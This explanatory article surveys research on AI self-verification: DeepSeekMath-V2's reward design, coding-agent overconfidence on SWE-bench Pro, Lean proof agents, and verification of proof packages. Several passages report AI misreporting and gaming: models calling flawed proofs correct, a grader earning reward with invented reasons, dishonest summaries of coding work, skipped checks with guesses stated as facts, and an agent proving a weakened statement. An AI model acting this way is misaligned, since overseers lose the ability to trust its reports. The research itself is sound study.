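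An outside test makes the result more convincing. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. The procedure scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

Part of the improvement may come from having more room to finish the proof rather than from checking it. Gemini nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt at an olympiad problem, and the next step gave it a new token budget. A fair comparison would give the same number of tokens to a procedure that continues the work without grading it.

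### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Huang and Yang relied on prompts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), researchers at DeepSeek instead trained a model to grade proofs, because a model rewarded for final answers can earn the reward with bad reasoning. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained grader easily found flaws.

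To train that grader, mathematicians gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The closer the grader's score was to theirs, the higher its reward. But it could still receive the full reward if it gave a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, again using scores from mathematicians, to check whether the faults listed in the first grader's reports were real. When they added this check to the first grader's reward, the average quality of its reports, as judged by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

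They then trained a model to write proofs and grade them honestly. Leaving aside the format requirement, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{report}}$$

Here $s$ is the trained grader's score for the proof, which is also $R_{\text{proof}}$, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $R_{\text{report}}$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If the self-assessment is otherwise sound, the rewards are:

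| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The model gets a higher reward for reporting that its proof failed than for presenting the proof as correct, and the highest reward for repairing the proof before submitting it. As the proofs improved, the automated graders needed new training examples. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by these graders replaced human scoring entirely.

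The finished model can improve a proof by itself. It writes one, grades it and revises it until it gives the proof full marks or has made eight attempts. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, more attempts led to better proofs, and the proofs the model rated highest were much better than average. The researchers scored the proofs with their own grader, so the scores would not reflect any errors that both the grader and the model overlook.

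Results from competitions don't have this limitation, because mathematicians scored the final proofs. On each competition problem, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

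The proofs of the problems the model fully solved had also passed all of its own checks, and when it fell short, it usually identified the real faults. Its training used scores from people, and people graded the results afterwards, but no one told the model whether a proof was right while it worked. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to check its own work usefully, at least on contest proofs and with thousands of checks per problem.

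### How well do agents judge their finished work?

Most coding agents have had no comparable training in grading their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems that usually require changes to several files. One agent wrote a patch. A second agent running on the same model then read the patch and the surrounding code, and estimated the probability that the patch worked. It couldn't run the code or see test results.

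Other agents made the same estimate either before work began or after being told to look for bugs in the finished patch. The last three columns give the AUROC of each kind of estimate, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Patches that worked (%) | Average estimate after review (%) | AUROC before the work | AUROC after review | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
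| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and an ordinary review barely separated good patches from bad ones. Estimates made before the work were slightly better for every model, even though the reviewing agent had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences in AUROC is statistically reliable.

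Looking for bugs made the agents less overconfident. In one task, an unsuccessful patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would still leave the field out.

However, the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, 11 to 12 points. Adjusting the model's ordinary estimates to match its past success rate would have worked better. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that they found some real faults.

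Favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches higher estimates than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own, and both were overconfident whether or not the patches were their own. The reviewers also worked in a fresh context, so leniency toward work in the model's own turn can't be the cause.

In *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary review is weak because the model checks the patch with the same understanding of the bug it used to write it. Their method, which adds an independent check based on reconstruction, raised success rates by 7.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.6 for MiniMax-2.5. It also did better than Self-Refine, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

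Some evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's testing. Anthropic released one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), it lists the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. However, an honest summary can still be wrong if the model has misjudged its work.

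The same system card also covers failures in everyday use at Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, lists cases in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. So a model that can check its work may still not do so unless its training or instructions make it.

### Agents with a proof checker

Recent formal mathematics can look like very large-scale self-correction. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the project's platform, reports that the agents took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements,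 checked one another's statements, and proved them.

Lean gave the agents external feedback by rejecting attempts that didn't work, and they could try again until it accepted their proofs. The project shows what models can do with a reliable checker, but it doesn't measure how often they would have noticed their mistakes without one.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used another program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Ordinary software rarely has a reference statement to compare against. An agent asked to prove that its program works often has to write the statement it will prove, and can make the proof easy by choosing a weak one.

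Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested whether a model can notice defects that a proof checker misses. They prepared 12 sound packages of programs, statements and proofs, and 12 with a planted defect. All 24 passed the proof checker. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. But the researchers had planted these defects, and models often miss their own mistakes. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna had to state and prove what a short loop for adding numbers does. In two of its three attempts, it proved a statement that covered only inputs of zero or less, and a separate check of the inputs rejected it.
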